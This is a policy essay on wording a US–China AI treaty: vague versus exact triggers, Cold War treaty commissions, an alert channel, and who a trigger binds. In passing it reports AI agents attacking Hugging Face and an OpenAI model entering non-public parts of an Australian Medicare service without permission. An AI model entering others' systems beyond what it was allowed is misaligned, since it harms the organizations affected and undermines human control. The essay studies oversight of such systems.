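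If a laboratory with 500 researchers runs 20,000 experiments a week and each researcher is credited with five, the rule treats 87.5 percent as AI-run. Crediting each researcher with ten lowers the figure to 75 percent. The laboratory could evade the rule by hiring people to sign for experiments or by bundling a hundred small ones into a single job. Interviews would probably expose the signers, and a limit on the computation in one job would stop most of the bundling.

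## Choose between exact and vague wording

Counting rules work only where both governments will agree to a number. On some terms they won't, because they know they disagree or because any number would visibly favor one of them. Negotiators can then use deliberately vague wording that both can sign, a practice diplomats call constructive ambiguity.

### What vague wording buys and what it costs

The international lawyer Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, explains why governments accept unclear texts. A state that is losing an argument may push for unclear language to limit its loss, and unclear language lets two evenly matched states each claim victory at home. Byers also cites the lawyer Richard Bilder's older argument that waiting for a clear text can be worse, because interests diverge more openly over time and positions harden.

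Climate negotiators rely on such wording. *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016), by a State Department lawyer, lists 31 ways they have resolved disputes, including punctuation. The 2015 Paris Agreement uses "should" instead of "shall" for developed countries' economy-wide emission targets. The United States would not accept "shall", because a binding duty would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

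Vague wording also protects secrets. In the earlier example, when the Americans refused a 100-hour threshold, a rival's estimate of the chance that they had a secret 160-hour model rose from 20 to 43 percent. Refusing the phrase "a substantial share of research" would reveal much less.

Vague wording also goes out of date more slowly. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁶ in three years, and a trigger set at 10²⁸ would miss it. A trigger worded as "a model able to replace most researchers" would still mean roughly what it meant at signing.

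But a trigger needs a starting date, and a vague phrase doesn't set one. Suppose limits begin when AI "can do an engineer's work". The follower takes this to mean a task of 40 hours, one working week, and the leader a task of 2,000 hours, one working year. If the leader's models start at METR's 27 hours and their task length doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach the follower's threshold in about 2 months and the leader's in about 22. For the 20 months in between, the follower would insist that the limits applied and the leader would deny it. An exact threshold would also leave a period of doubt, but only about 7 months with a single test accurate to within a factor of two.

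If limits bind each state separately, the leader is the first to reach the range where the phrase is open to dispute, and it decides for itself whether the phrase applies. Vagueness therefore tends to favor the leader, as it favored the side preparing to deploy a larger missile under SALT I. The dispute also arises when the leader has the most to lose by conceding. If the leader says the phrase doesn't apply yet, it has to explain why, which may reveal the secrets that the vague wording was meant to protect.

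### Three kinds of unclear wording

People use "ambiguity" for three different problems, and each needs its own remedy.

| Kind of wording | Past example | Example in a trigger | What the parties end up disputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "Significantly greater" missile volume in SALT I | Limits begin when AI does "a substantial share" of research | Cases near the edge |
| Double reading, known to both sides | The English and French texts of Resolution 242 | One side takes "AI research" to include chip design, the other does not | What they agreed to |
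| Exact condition with a vague consequence | "Serious consequences" in Resolution 1441 | At 10²⁸ FLOP the parties "take appropriate measures" | What each now has to do |

More evidence helps with a vague term because it shows how far a case is from the term's boundary, but it doesn't help with a clause that has two readings, since both may be exact. Only further bargaining can settle which reading applies, and the parties have already tried that and failed. A vague consequence is the easiest of the three problems to miss, because a clause with a precise number looks finished.

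### Agreements that rested on different readings

The strongest case for leaving some differences alone is *Constructive Illusions* (2014), by the political scientist Grynaviski. He argues that rivals sometimes cooperate because they misunderstand each other, whereas most scholars of international relations expect understanding to help. He borrows a phrase from the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, "a superb agreement based on complete misunderstanding." Real understanding can expose conflicts of interest or ideology that nobody can settle. His evidence is US–Soviet cooperation between 1972 and 1979, according to George Washington University's notice of the book (2014).

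In the Basic Principles of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev each promised not to seek advantage at the other's expense. Washington hoped this would restrain Soviet support for revolutionary movements abroad. Moscow valued it mainly as recognition that it was America's equal, and kept supporting those movements. The two governments signed many other agreements in those years, then quarreled over the Middle East and Angola.

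One relationship in one decade can't show how much the two sides would have achieved if they had understood each other better. Good relations had ended by the close of 1979, and a critic could blame the same misunderstandings. A negotiator also can't plan to misunderstand the other side. One who notices that the other side has misread a clause and keeps quiet is relying on a difference in interpretation that only he knows about. The argument is better taken as advice not to demand agreement on motives. An American delegation that fears losing control of AI and a Chinese one that mainly wants to slow American laboratories could sign the same FLOP limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 similarly served backers who variously wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018).

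Governments knowingly adopted ambiguous wording in Security Council Resolution 242. After the war of June 1967, the Council called on Israel to withdraw. The French text refers to "the occupied territories", but the English text refers only to "territories occupied in the recent conflict", which leaves room for Israel to keep some. Byers cites the French lawyer Guy de Lacharrière, who reports that some delegations would accept the resolution only in French and others only in English, and that Israel pressed hard for the difference. Without it, the Council would probably have adopted nothing. Governments still argue over the wording 59 years later.

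ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts from September. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while China's State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident. This does little harm in an announcement, but a treaty needs a list of agreed translations for its main terms and a rule for which language prevails when the versions differ.

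Ambiguous wording that favors neither side at first can favor one side later. Byers cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in which one sentence lets members exclude plants from patents and the next requires them to protect plant varieties, by patents or by some other effective system. The parties promised to review the provision after four years. Byers suspects that the states that wanted plant patents gained, because later negotiators would interpret the contradiction in light of the agreement's purpose, which is to protect intellectual property. Likewise, a disputed phrase in a trigger clause will probably come to cover automated research if the preamble says that the treaty exists to keep AI under human control, but it may not if the preamble names only misuse.

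### A breach with no stated consequence

In the autumn of 2002 the United States wanted to threaten Iraq with war, and France, Russia and China wanted to prevent a war. After eight weeks of negotiation, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and said that any further failure would be another breach. If inspectors reported one, the Council would meet at once to "consider" the situation, and continued violations would bring "serious consequences". The resolution does not specify what those consequences were or who could impose them.

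Britain argued that the Council had authorized force against Iraq in 1990, had only suspended that authority in the 1991 ceasefire, and had revived it by finding a material breach. It added that the resolution required the Council only to "consider" the next report, and that members had tried and failed to add a duty to decide. Opponents replied that the ceasefire had ended the 1990 authority. They pointed out that the Council had not used "all necessary means", its customary phrase for permitting force, and that every member, including the United States and Britain, had publicly denied that the resolution made war automatic. Byers finds both arguments plausible and concludes that the members almost certainly intended the resolution to support both, or at least saw that it did.

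Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction*, written at the time of the vote, predicted that if Iraq merely repeated that it had no banned weapons, Washington and London would call that grounds for war and others would disagree. Iraq submitted its declaration on 7 December and denied having any. The same day, the Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), a legal opinion for the vice president's counsel, concluded that false statements alone would be a further material breach. But the resolution mentioned false statements "and" a failure to cooperate, so someone else could have read it as requiring both for a breach.

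Byers also cites press reports that the French ambassador advised Washington in February 2003 not to seek a second resolution. Without one, the legality of a war would be unclear, but a failed attempt to get one would leave no doubt that the war was illegal. On this account, even an opponent of the war preferred to leave its legality unclear. France and Russia could keep saying that force needed the Council's consent, and an American invasion would not openly break or rewrite the rule. Byers calls such ambiguity a safety valve that buys time. The invasion began a little over four months after the vote.

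Byers bases his reading on the text and on journalists' accounts, and he grants that each government probably believed its own interpretation. Nobody can know whether the United States would have attacked sooner without the resolution. The Council was also imposing duties on a third country, whereas parties to a trigger would be interpreting their own duties. Still, the members seem to have learned from the episode, as Byers notes that they worded the next resolutions on Iraq very tightly. *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), which updates his article, traces redundancies, contradictions and imprecise terms through the Council's resolutions on force.

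A drafter can learn two things from the case. First, verbs matter. Under "the parties shall consider limits", the leading state can attend the meeting and change nothing, but it can't do so under "shall agree on limits within 90 days, failing which the limits in the annex apply". Second, even an undisputed finding may have no effect if the required response is vague. If both states accept that a laboratory has used 10²⁸ FLOP but the clause prescribes "appropriate measures", the leading state can respond with only a press release.

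### Wording that meets new technology

The ABM Treaty, which strictly limited defenses against long-range missiles, was the best test of the claim that vague terms survive technical change. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It defined a defensive system by its purpose and described such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Nobody could yet build a laser that shot down missiles, so an attached statement said the two countries would discuss specific limits if systems "based on other physical principles" were created.

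In October 1985, when Reagan wanted to develop defenses in space, his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. It argued that the bans covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972, since otherwise the statement about other principles would have been unnecessary. The United States could therefore develop and test lasers in space, and only deployment would have to wait for talks. Under the older reading, "currently" showed that the definition included future technology, so the bans covered lasers in space too. The statement then dealt with the one case the bans left open, fixed systems on land.

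Most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected the new reading, and so did Moscow. The administration maintained that the new reading was correct but promised to keep its research within the old one. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and sided with the critics in 1987, and Congress restricted money for the tests. President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the old reading in 1993.

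So the wording did last, in that the treaty still applied to weapons nobody had been able to build. But its own Senate did most to restrain the United States. The duty to discuss did little, because either party could refuse. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), Moscow had always rejected American proposals for limited or cooperative defenses. It first agreed in October 1991, less than three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, to discuss a system that would violate the treaty.

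The same treaty was more exact about new early-warning radars, which had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1983 American analysts found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed for six years that the radar tracked objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted, before admitting the violation in 1989. The exact rule left Moscow with only one excuse, and the radar's position and direction were evidence against it, but the rule did not prevent the breach or produce a quick confession.

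A vague clause may also work until the thing it covers becomes scarce. *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008) uses the Israeli–Jordanian water agreement to examine when the ambiguity that helps close a negotiation starts to make the agreement harder to manage. The 1994 peace treaty promised Jordan additional water without settling where it would come from or who would pay, and it had no rule for sharing water during a drought. The agreement also had benefits, according to *Water Diplomacy* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. The two governments formed a joint committee with three officials from each side, and the negotiators could postpone the most sensitive issues and avoid a backlash at home.

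During the drought of 1999, Israel announced that it would cut its deliveries by more than half. Jordan protested that the treaty allowed no such cut, and although the treaty survived, the governments had to negotiate a solution in the middle of the shortage. This is one agreement between two neighbors at peace who can both measure a river, so it is weak evidence about rivals who can't see into each other's laboratories. Still, just as a drought clause would have been easy to write in a wet year, the consequences of crossing a threshold for automated research are easier to write while no laboratory is close to it.

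### Firm and flexible terms in one text

These histories can't separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the task, because states usually keep vague wording for what they least want to do. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines a text in which the wording depended little on the difficulty, the Paris Principles of 1991. The Principles call on every country to set up an agency to monitor human rights, and list features it should have. About fifty people from 35 countries, few of them speaking for governments, met for three days. A group of four wrote the draft, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. Chance largely determined which features got "shall" and which got "may". Experts later rated the two sets of features almost equally hard to carry out, 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale.

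Linos and Pegram recorded 22 features of national human rights agencies in 107 countries. The Paris Principles, drafted at a 1991 meeting, firmly recommended eight of these features, recommended nine in flexible wording, and left out five. An agency set up after the meeting had a 0.74 probability of having a given firmly recommended feature, against 0.55 for one the Principles left out. Flexible wording had no more effect than leaving a feature out.

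| Probability that an agency had the feature | Set up before the meeting | Set up after it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The bottom row is the worrying one because authoritarian governments seem to have put their effort where critics could check it and done less on the rest. A weak recommendation may therefore have been worse than none. Linos and Pegram warn that states may likewise focus on firm duties to cut emissions and neglect vaguely worded duties to adapt to climate change.

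The before-and-after comparison involves different countries, and Linos and Pegram call it tentative. It includes only 30 authoritarian states. The data describe how governments designed agencies, not how they treated people, and the Principles were not binding. Under an AI treaty, a rival's compliance would also depend on the other side's, which is not true of human rights agencies. Even so, the result is relevant to an American delegation choosing between exact and vague wording. In 1987 senators held their own government to the stricter reading of a vague clause. No Chinese legislature would do the same, so a vague trigger could bind Washington more tightly than Beijing.

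Grynaviski's history concerns whether states cooperate at all, while this study concerns what they do with a text once they have it, so the two conflict less than they seem to. As an invented example, suppose an exact trigger has a one in four chance of being signed and, if signed, would start the limits on time eight times in ten. A vague one has a three in four chance of being signed but would start them on time only two times in ten. The exact trigger then succeeds 20 percent of the time and the vague one 15 percent, though a slightly higher success rate once signed would put the vague trigger ahead. The choice usually depends on whether the parties could sharpen the vague text later, and the missile, water and Iraq cases give little reason to expect that unless the text sets a date for it.

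### Testing the phrases of 2026

Three questions reveal most of the weaknesses in a proposed phrase: whether it rules out any conduct, who decides whether the condition has been met, and whether either side can deny that it has. The table applies these questions to the phrases now in circulation.

| Phrase | Conduct it clearly rules out | Who decides | How a state could deny that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
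| "Genuine security threat" | None | Nobody named, though Chinese commentators want a jointly drawn line | Call the other side's worry competition in disguise |
| "Minimum guardrails" | None | Each government | Point to any rule it already has |
| "Under human control" | Research by a system that no person can stop | In practice, the developer | Name an employee who approves the work |
| "Serious incidents" | None, since it only prompts a report | The government that has the incident | Call the event a malfunction or a test |

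"Genuine security threat" is a poor trigger because "genuine" leaves each government to judge the other's sincerity. The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), should clearly qualify. But an American official could call it a failed test that the company has dealt with, and a Chinese official could say the same of the next Chinese incident. Drafters could keep the phrase if they attached a list of qualifying events, such as an AI system entering another organization's computers without permission.

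"Minimum guardrails" can't serve as a trigger at all. It names the limits and gives no condition for starting them.

"Under human control" works best, since both governments could at least agree that a system nobody can stop is not under human control. The phrase worked for nuclear weapons because only one decision, the order to launch, has to be controlled. Automated research involves thousands of decisions a week, so a usable version would list the ones humans must control, such as starting a large training run or giving a model access to more chips.

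"Serious incidents" is the phrase closest to being put into use. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments were still developing the alert channel on 12 November. Lim and Kok write that Bessent had proposed notifying incidents that could threaten national security, without explaining how. A vague phrase does less damage here than in a trigger, because an unnecessary call does little harm. But a government that doesn't want to call can decide that the incident was not serious.

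### A vague principle with exact indicators

Negotiators can combine vague and exact wording in one clause by stating a principle that both leaders already endorse and attaching a few exact indicators that oblige the parties to talk. A draft might read as follows.

- **Principle:** people remain in control of AI systems that develop other AI systems.
- **First indicator:** a developer uses, for its own research, a model with a time horizon above 80 hours on agreed tests.
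- **Second indicator:** more than half of a developer's research computation goes to experiments that no person approved.
- **Third indicator:** an AI system enters another organization's computers without permission.
- **Duty:** when any indicator is met, the parties meet within 14 days. If they have not agreed on limits 90 days later, the limits in an annex begin.

The numbers are easier to accept here than in an ordinary trigger, because crossing one starts talks, not an immediate halt. Under the earlier assumptions, the leader's models reach 80 hours in 5.6 months and 160 hours in 9.2. That gap of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is just enough for the 104 days of talks the draft allows.

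The sentence about the annex will be the hardest to negotiate. Without it, the clause only commits the parties to discuss new technology, as the ABM Treaty did, and the leading state could keep talking until it had finished the work. But including it turns the clause into a delayed trigger, so the parties would have to argue over numbers again. Both sides might accept a mild annex, for example one that requires them to seal research records, admit an outside assessor and start no larger training run while the talks continue. They would leave harsher limits for a later agreement.

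The results on the Paris Principles suggest another weakness, which is that states and companies will focus on the indicators and neglect the principle. A laboratory could stay below them by holding its internal model at 79 hours or having a junior employee approve half the experiments. The text should make clear that staying below every indicator does not prove compliance with the principle, and it should let either state call a meeting on the basis of the principle alone. A cap of perhaps two such meetings a year would keep a rival from using them to seek out secrets.

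The duty to meet also has to cover cases where one side doesn't answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that an alert system needs designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, and that the two sides could set these up without first trusting each other. The draft could use the classification to define the third indicator. It could also count the 90 days from the day one side asks the other's designated contact for a meeting, whether or not the other side answers.

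## Set up a body to interpret the terms

The draft clause sends disputed cases to a meeting, but delegations that first meet in a crisis will waste much of their 90 days agreeing on procedure. Washington and Moscow avoided this by creating consultative commissions, standing bodies in which the parties settle questions about what a treaty's terms mean.

### How the treaty commissions worked

The ABM Treaty created the first such body in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, which also handled the SALT limits on offensive missiles. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a small staff of diplomats, officers and technical specialists. They met in Geneva at least twice a year. The sessions were private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Because there were only two parties, both had to agree to every decision.

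The commission could consider questions about compliance and situations that either side found ambiguous. Each government chose what information to give the commission, and neither could demand more. This was tolerable because satellites and radars supplied most of the evidence.

Two later commissions kept this basic design. START I had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which grew to five members when the Soviet Union broke up. New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which also had to meet at least twice a year. That commission could change the treaty's protocol, the long technical text attached to it, if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", though the treaty did not define "substantive". Any other change was an amendment, which in the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

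### What they settled

The first commission worked well when both sides wanted to resolve a problem. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had fallen behind in dismantling old missile launchers that it was replacing with new ones on submarines. It admitted in the commission that 41 launchers were overdue and promised to finish by 1 June. It also promised to begin no more sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers before then, and it kept both promises.

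The commission did its best interpretive work on the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". The ABM Treaty banned such tests of air-defense missiles and radars to keep either country from turning its aircraft defenses into a missile defense. It did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 American analysts saw a radar of the Soviet SA-5 air-defense system apparently tracking long-range missiles in flight. Moscow replied that it used such radars for safety and measurement on its test ranges, which the treaty allowed. American officials raised the matter in the commission in 1975, and the activity soon stopped.

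In November 1978 the two sides agreed on what counted as testing in an ABM mode. An interceptor counted if it tried to hit a long-range missile in flight, or a target that flew like one, whether or not it succeeded. A radar counted if it guided an interceptor to such a target, or tracked the target together with a radar that did. In June 1985 they also limited the use of air-defense equipment at a test range during missile-defense tests, so nobody had to work out what the equipment had been doing.

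The 1985 rule would transfer well to automated research. Inspectors may be unable to tell whether a coding agent contributed to a restricted experiment, so a commission could bar such agents from the cluster while the experiment runs.

### Where they failed

American officials took the Krasnoyarsk radar to the commission in 1983, but the Soviet commissioner could simply repeat that it tracked objects in space. In 1985 Moscow offered to stop building it if the United States gave up modernizing its own radars in Greenland and Britain, but Washington refused. The foreign ministers settled the question in September 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze told James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions.

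Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the commission "an Orwellian memory hole" for American complaints. He disliked its privacy, but that privacy had also made it easier for Moscow to admit in 1976 that it was behind schedule in dismantling launchers.

Another dispute was over which missiles counted as strategic. The treaty barred each side from giving its other missiles the ability to counter strategic missiles, but did not specify how fast or far a missile had to fly to be strategic. In November 1993 the United States, which wanted to build defenses against shorter-range missiles, asked the commission to clarify this. In September 1997 the parties agreed not to test these defenses against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers. Interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometers a second were legal if they were not tested against such targets. The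 parties accepted the same test limit for faster interceptors but could not agree whether obeying it was enough to make them legal, so each government would judge its own.

In 1994 Congress had required the Senate's consent for any substantive change to the treaty. President Clinton never submitted the 1997 texts to the Senate, and they had not taken effect when the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Calling a text an amendment instead of a clarification therefore gave a third party, the Senate, a veto.

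New START's commission could not settle a Russian complaint that the United States had converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52 bombers in a way that Russia could not confirm. The commission last met in October 2021. A session was due to open in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia postponed it the day before, and the State Department later declared Russia's refusal to meet a violation. Russia then suspended the treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026, ending the commission's legal basis.

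Simple notifications have lasted better. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

### Let the terms expire

A state may turn against a clearly worded agreement because it has turned out to favor the other side. One remedy is to give the agreement a fixed term and then renegotiate it. In *Contracting around International Agreements*, Barbara Koremenos (2005) argues that states choose a fixed term more often when they are unsure how the benefits will be divided. They choose it less often when renegotiation is expensive or when they will be unable to tell whether a change came from the agreement or from something else. Her predictions broadly fit a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, but the sample doesn't show whether the treaties with fixed terms worked better.

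All three conditions apply to a trigger. Uncertainty about who will gain is high, which favors a short agreement. But if AI progress slowed after the limits began, the two sides could disagree about whether the limits or a lack of new ideas caused it, and so about whether to renew. Renegotiation is also slow, while METR's time horizon grows about tenfold a year.

Negotiators could tie the agreement's length to AI progress instead of the calendar. The agreement might come up for review whenever the best public model's time horizon has quadrupled. That would be every seven months at today's pace, or every fourteen if horizons doubled only every seven months. The old terms should stay in force for a few months after each review begins. Otherwise, a side that wants the agreement to lapse could just wait.

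### The alert channel of September 2026

The closest thing Washington and Beijing have to a commission is the channel for AI incidents that their presidents agreed on in September. Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed it days earlier, in talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, and said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

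Bessent later said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that no public document explained who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified, or what either side should do after an alert. It also reports Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and a shared understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

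Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, worked on these gaps before the channel existed. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they point out that calls on one existing military line need 48 hours' notice, and that China did not answer the leaders' hotline after an American and a Chinese plane collided near Hainan in 2001. They want civilian agencies to run the new channel and use it routinely so that it works in an emergency. It would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, not arguments about blame or broader disputes over AI governance.

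Their design suits emergencies but not triggers. They define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, and they explicitly exclude problems that develop slowly. A laboratory whose models passed 160 hours would not have to report it. OpenAI probably would not have had to report that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June, since the company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The draft clause's third indicator, entry into another organization's computers without permission, would cover that case.

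In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that is closer to a consultative commission. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterward. They model it on the two countries' regular talks about military encounters at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are narrow, regular and useful to both. But China canceled those talks in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

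Any American delegation would have to keep the new body small. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A two-state commission that interprets only what both have signed is easier to defend against that objection than an international agency.

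### Who sits on an AI commission

The delegations at the May 2024 Geneva talks were poorly matched. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing treated the dialogue as part of steadying the whole relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialized channel for managing risk.

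A commission could require each side to send a diplomat who can sign for the government and a technical deputy who can read a test report. Elmgren and Koh suggest hosts that would supply both: the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. Bessent, who now leads the American side, has more access to the president than a State Department official would, but he also runs the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop work on definitions.

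Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the body. Industry knowledge is necessary, but an employee of Anthropic or DeepSeek who heard evidence about a competitor could pass it to their employer. Companies could instead brief their own country's delegation and stay out of the joint sessions.

### How fast it has to meet

Two sessions a year were frequent enough when missiles took a decade to build. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow over various intervals if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, though that pace may not hold over the longer ones.

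| Interval | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Deadline for a meeting in the draft clause | 9 percent |
| 30 days | Monthly sessions | 21 percent |
| 6 months | Two sessions a year | 3.2-fold |
| 20 months | The break in the maritime talks | 47-fold |
| 3 years | Defining "tested in an ABM mode" | about 1,000-fold |

Monthly sessions, with emergency sessions held within a few days when needed, would keep the growth between meetings well within the measurement error. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue, so this would be a large change. According to EconoTimes, they already plan to exchange their methods for testing advanced models, which the first sessions could cover.

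### What it may ask for and what it may change

Satellites can't show who designed an experiment, so an AI commission needs the right to demand evidence, which the Cold War commissions lacked. The treaty should list what the commission may request, for example a repeat of an agreed test, a record the laboratory has already sealed, or the access settings that determine whether agents can start experiments. Each side might be limited to four requests a year, since a rival could combine many small answers into a picture of the laboratory. A laboratory that refuses one item would have to offer another from the list, and the first refusal would not count as proof of a breach.

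The commission's power to interpret also needs a boundary, because replacing a worn-out test can change when a trigger is met even if the threshold stays the same. A change like the one that cut METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7 would delay a trigger by about 2.7 months. The treaty could let the commission replace a test only after running the old and new tests on the same models and rescaling the scores to match. Changes to the threshold or the limits would require amending the treaty.

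An AI commission can keep its debates private, but it should publish every agreed interpretation and the number of questions still open. The 1978 statement could remain secret because only two governments had to obey it, but dozens of companies would have to follow the commission's rulings.

### When the two sides deadlock

A body that decides by consent can't overrule the state it is investigating. If research continues during a deadlock, the accused state gains by stalling, as Moscow did over Krasnoyarsk. If research stops during a deadlock, a rival gains by making false complaints. Suppose a temporary measure costs the accused state *F* when the complaint is false, and spares the other state a loss of *M* when it is true. If the chance that it is true is *p*, the measure is worth taking when

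$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If halting all work with the disputed model has an *F* of 9 and an *M* of 6, the halt is justified only when the complaint is at least 60 percent likely to be true. A milder measure might be to seal the model's records and require a person to approve each experiment before the model starts it. If that measure has an *F* of 1 and an *M* of 4, the threshold is 20 percent. Two deadlocked delegations will not agree on *p* either, so the treaty should make the milder measure automatic and let someone other than the delegations decide on a full halt.

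The parties could have a panel interpret the terms, with one expert from each side and a chair from a third country, whom they choose at signing. India and Pakistan accepted a comparable arrangement in their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers, under which technical disagreements go to a neutral expert when their own commissioners can't resolve them. An expert ruled on India's Baglihar dam in 2007, almost two years after his appointment, and both governments accepted the result. But the treaty did not stop India from suspending its participation in 2025 after an attack on tourists in Kashmir.

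An AI panel would have to work much faster. If the commission has to meet within 14 days, gets 30 days to settle the question and then gives the panel 45, the procedure takes at most 89 days. That fits within the 90 days after which the draft clause's annex takes effect, if the count starts the day one side requests a meeting. The panel would rule only on whether an agreed indicator had been met, which should make it easier for Washington to accept. If one government refused to send its expert, the other two members could still rule, so a state could not block a finding by staying away, the way Russia blocked the last New START sessions.

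## Decide whom the trigger binds, and how heavily

A panel can rule that a laboratory has met an indicator, but the treaty must specify which states then have to stop. That choice can change one country's lead over the other by more months than the threshold does. The treaty can bind some states more heavily than others, as ozone and climate treaties have done for nearly forty years.

### What each rule does to a four-month lag

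In the earlier example of a test trigger at 160 hours, the leader reaches it after about 9 months and the follower after about 13. Under separate activation, the leader stops in month 9 and the follower, four months behind, continues until month 13, when its models are as good as the leader's. Under joint activation, both stop in month 9. The follower's best model then has a time horizon of about 74 hours (160 ÷ 2^(4/3.6)) and stays there for as long as the limits last.

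The leader therefore prefers joint activation, because it keeps its lead and can tell its public that the rival has stopped too, which answers Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause. The follower prefers separate activation, because joint activation would halt it at less than half the leader's level, on a date that depends only on the leader's progress.

The follower can also make a safety argument. The limits are meant to keep anyone from building systems above 160 hours, and a follower that goes from 74 to 160 builds nothing the leader doesn't already have. A Chinese delegate could say that joint activation mostly protects America's position. An American could reply that a second laboratory at 160 hours adds another place where an accident could happen, perhaps one with less experience controlling such models.

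Catching up could take longer than four months, because a halted leader leaves its rival less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. If *u* is the ratio of the progress the follower absorbs from the leader to the progress it makes itself at the moment of the halt, then

$$\frac{\text{catch-up time}}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\,\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

A follower that is 4 months behind and needs 12 months to catch up has a *u* of about 16, meaning 94 percent of its progress comes from the leader. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, so his model shows what that estimate implies but does not confirm it. Separate activation closes the lag in either case, and the disagreement is over whether that takes 4 months or 12.

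A tie may also hurt the leader less than it seems. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower secretly overtakes a leader that stays paused for 36 months. The leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, because at equal ability the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. A country with seven times its rival's computing power could likewise expect to pull ahead again once the limits ended. This advantage helps little if the follower can do lasting harm with its new models in the meantime, for example in cyberattacks.

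### A proposal that can be read both ways

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the best-known plan for a treaty that starts to bind only when AI becomes dangerous. Its director, Otto Barten, outlined the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME shortly after the 2024 American election. The signatories would "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once government AI safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control. A developer could continue if it showed that its model had less than a 0.002 percent chance a year of causing a loss of control, the risk Barten says society accepts from nuclear reactors.

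This reads like joint activation, since every signatory would halt once AI anywhere came too close. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a longer version that works model by model. Developers would submit any model above a compute threshold to audits, and states would have to pause its development if the institutes found that it posed an unacceptable risk. A Chinese model at 74 hours might pass its audit on the day an American model at 160 hours failed. The paper doesn't address whether the American failure would stop Chinese work.

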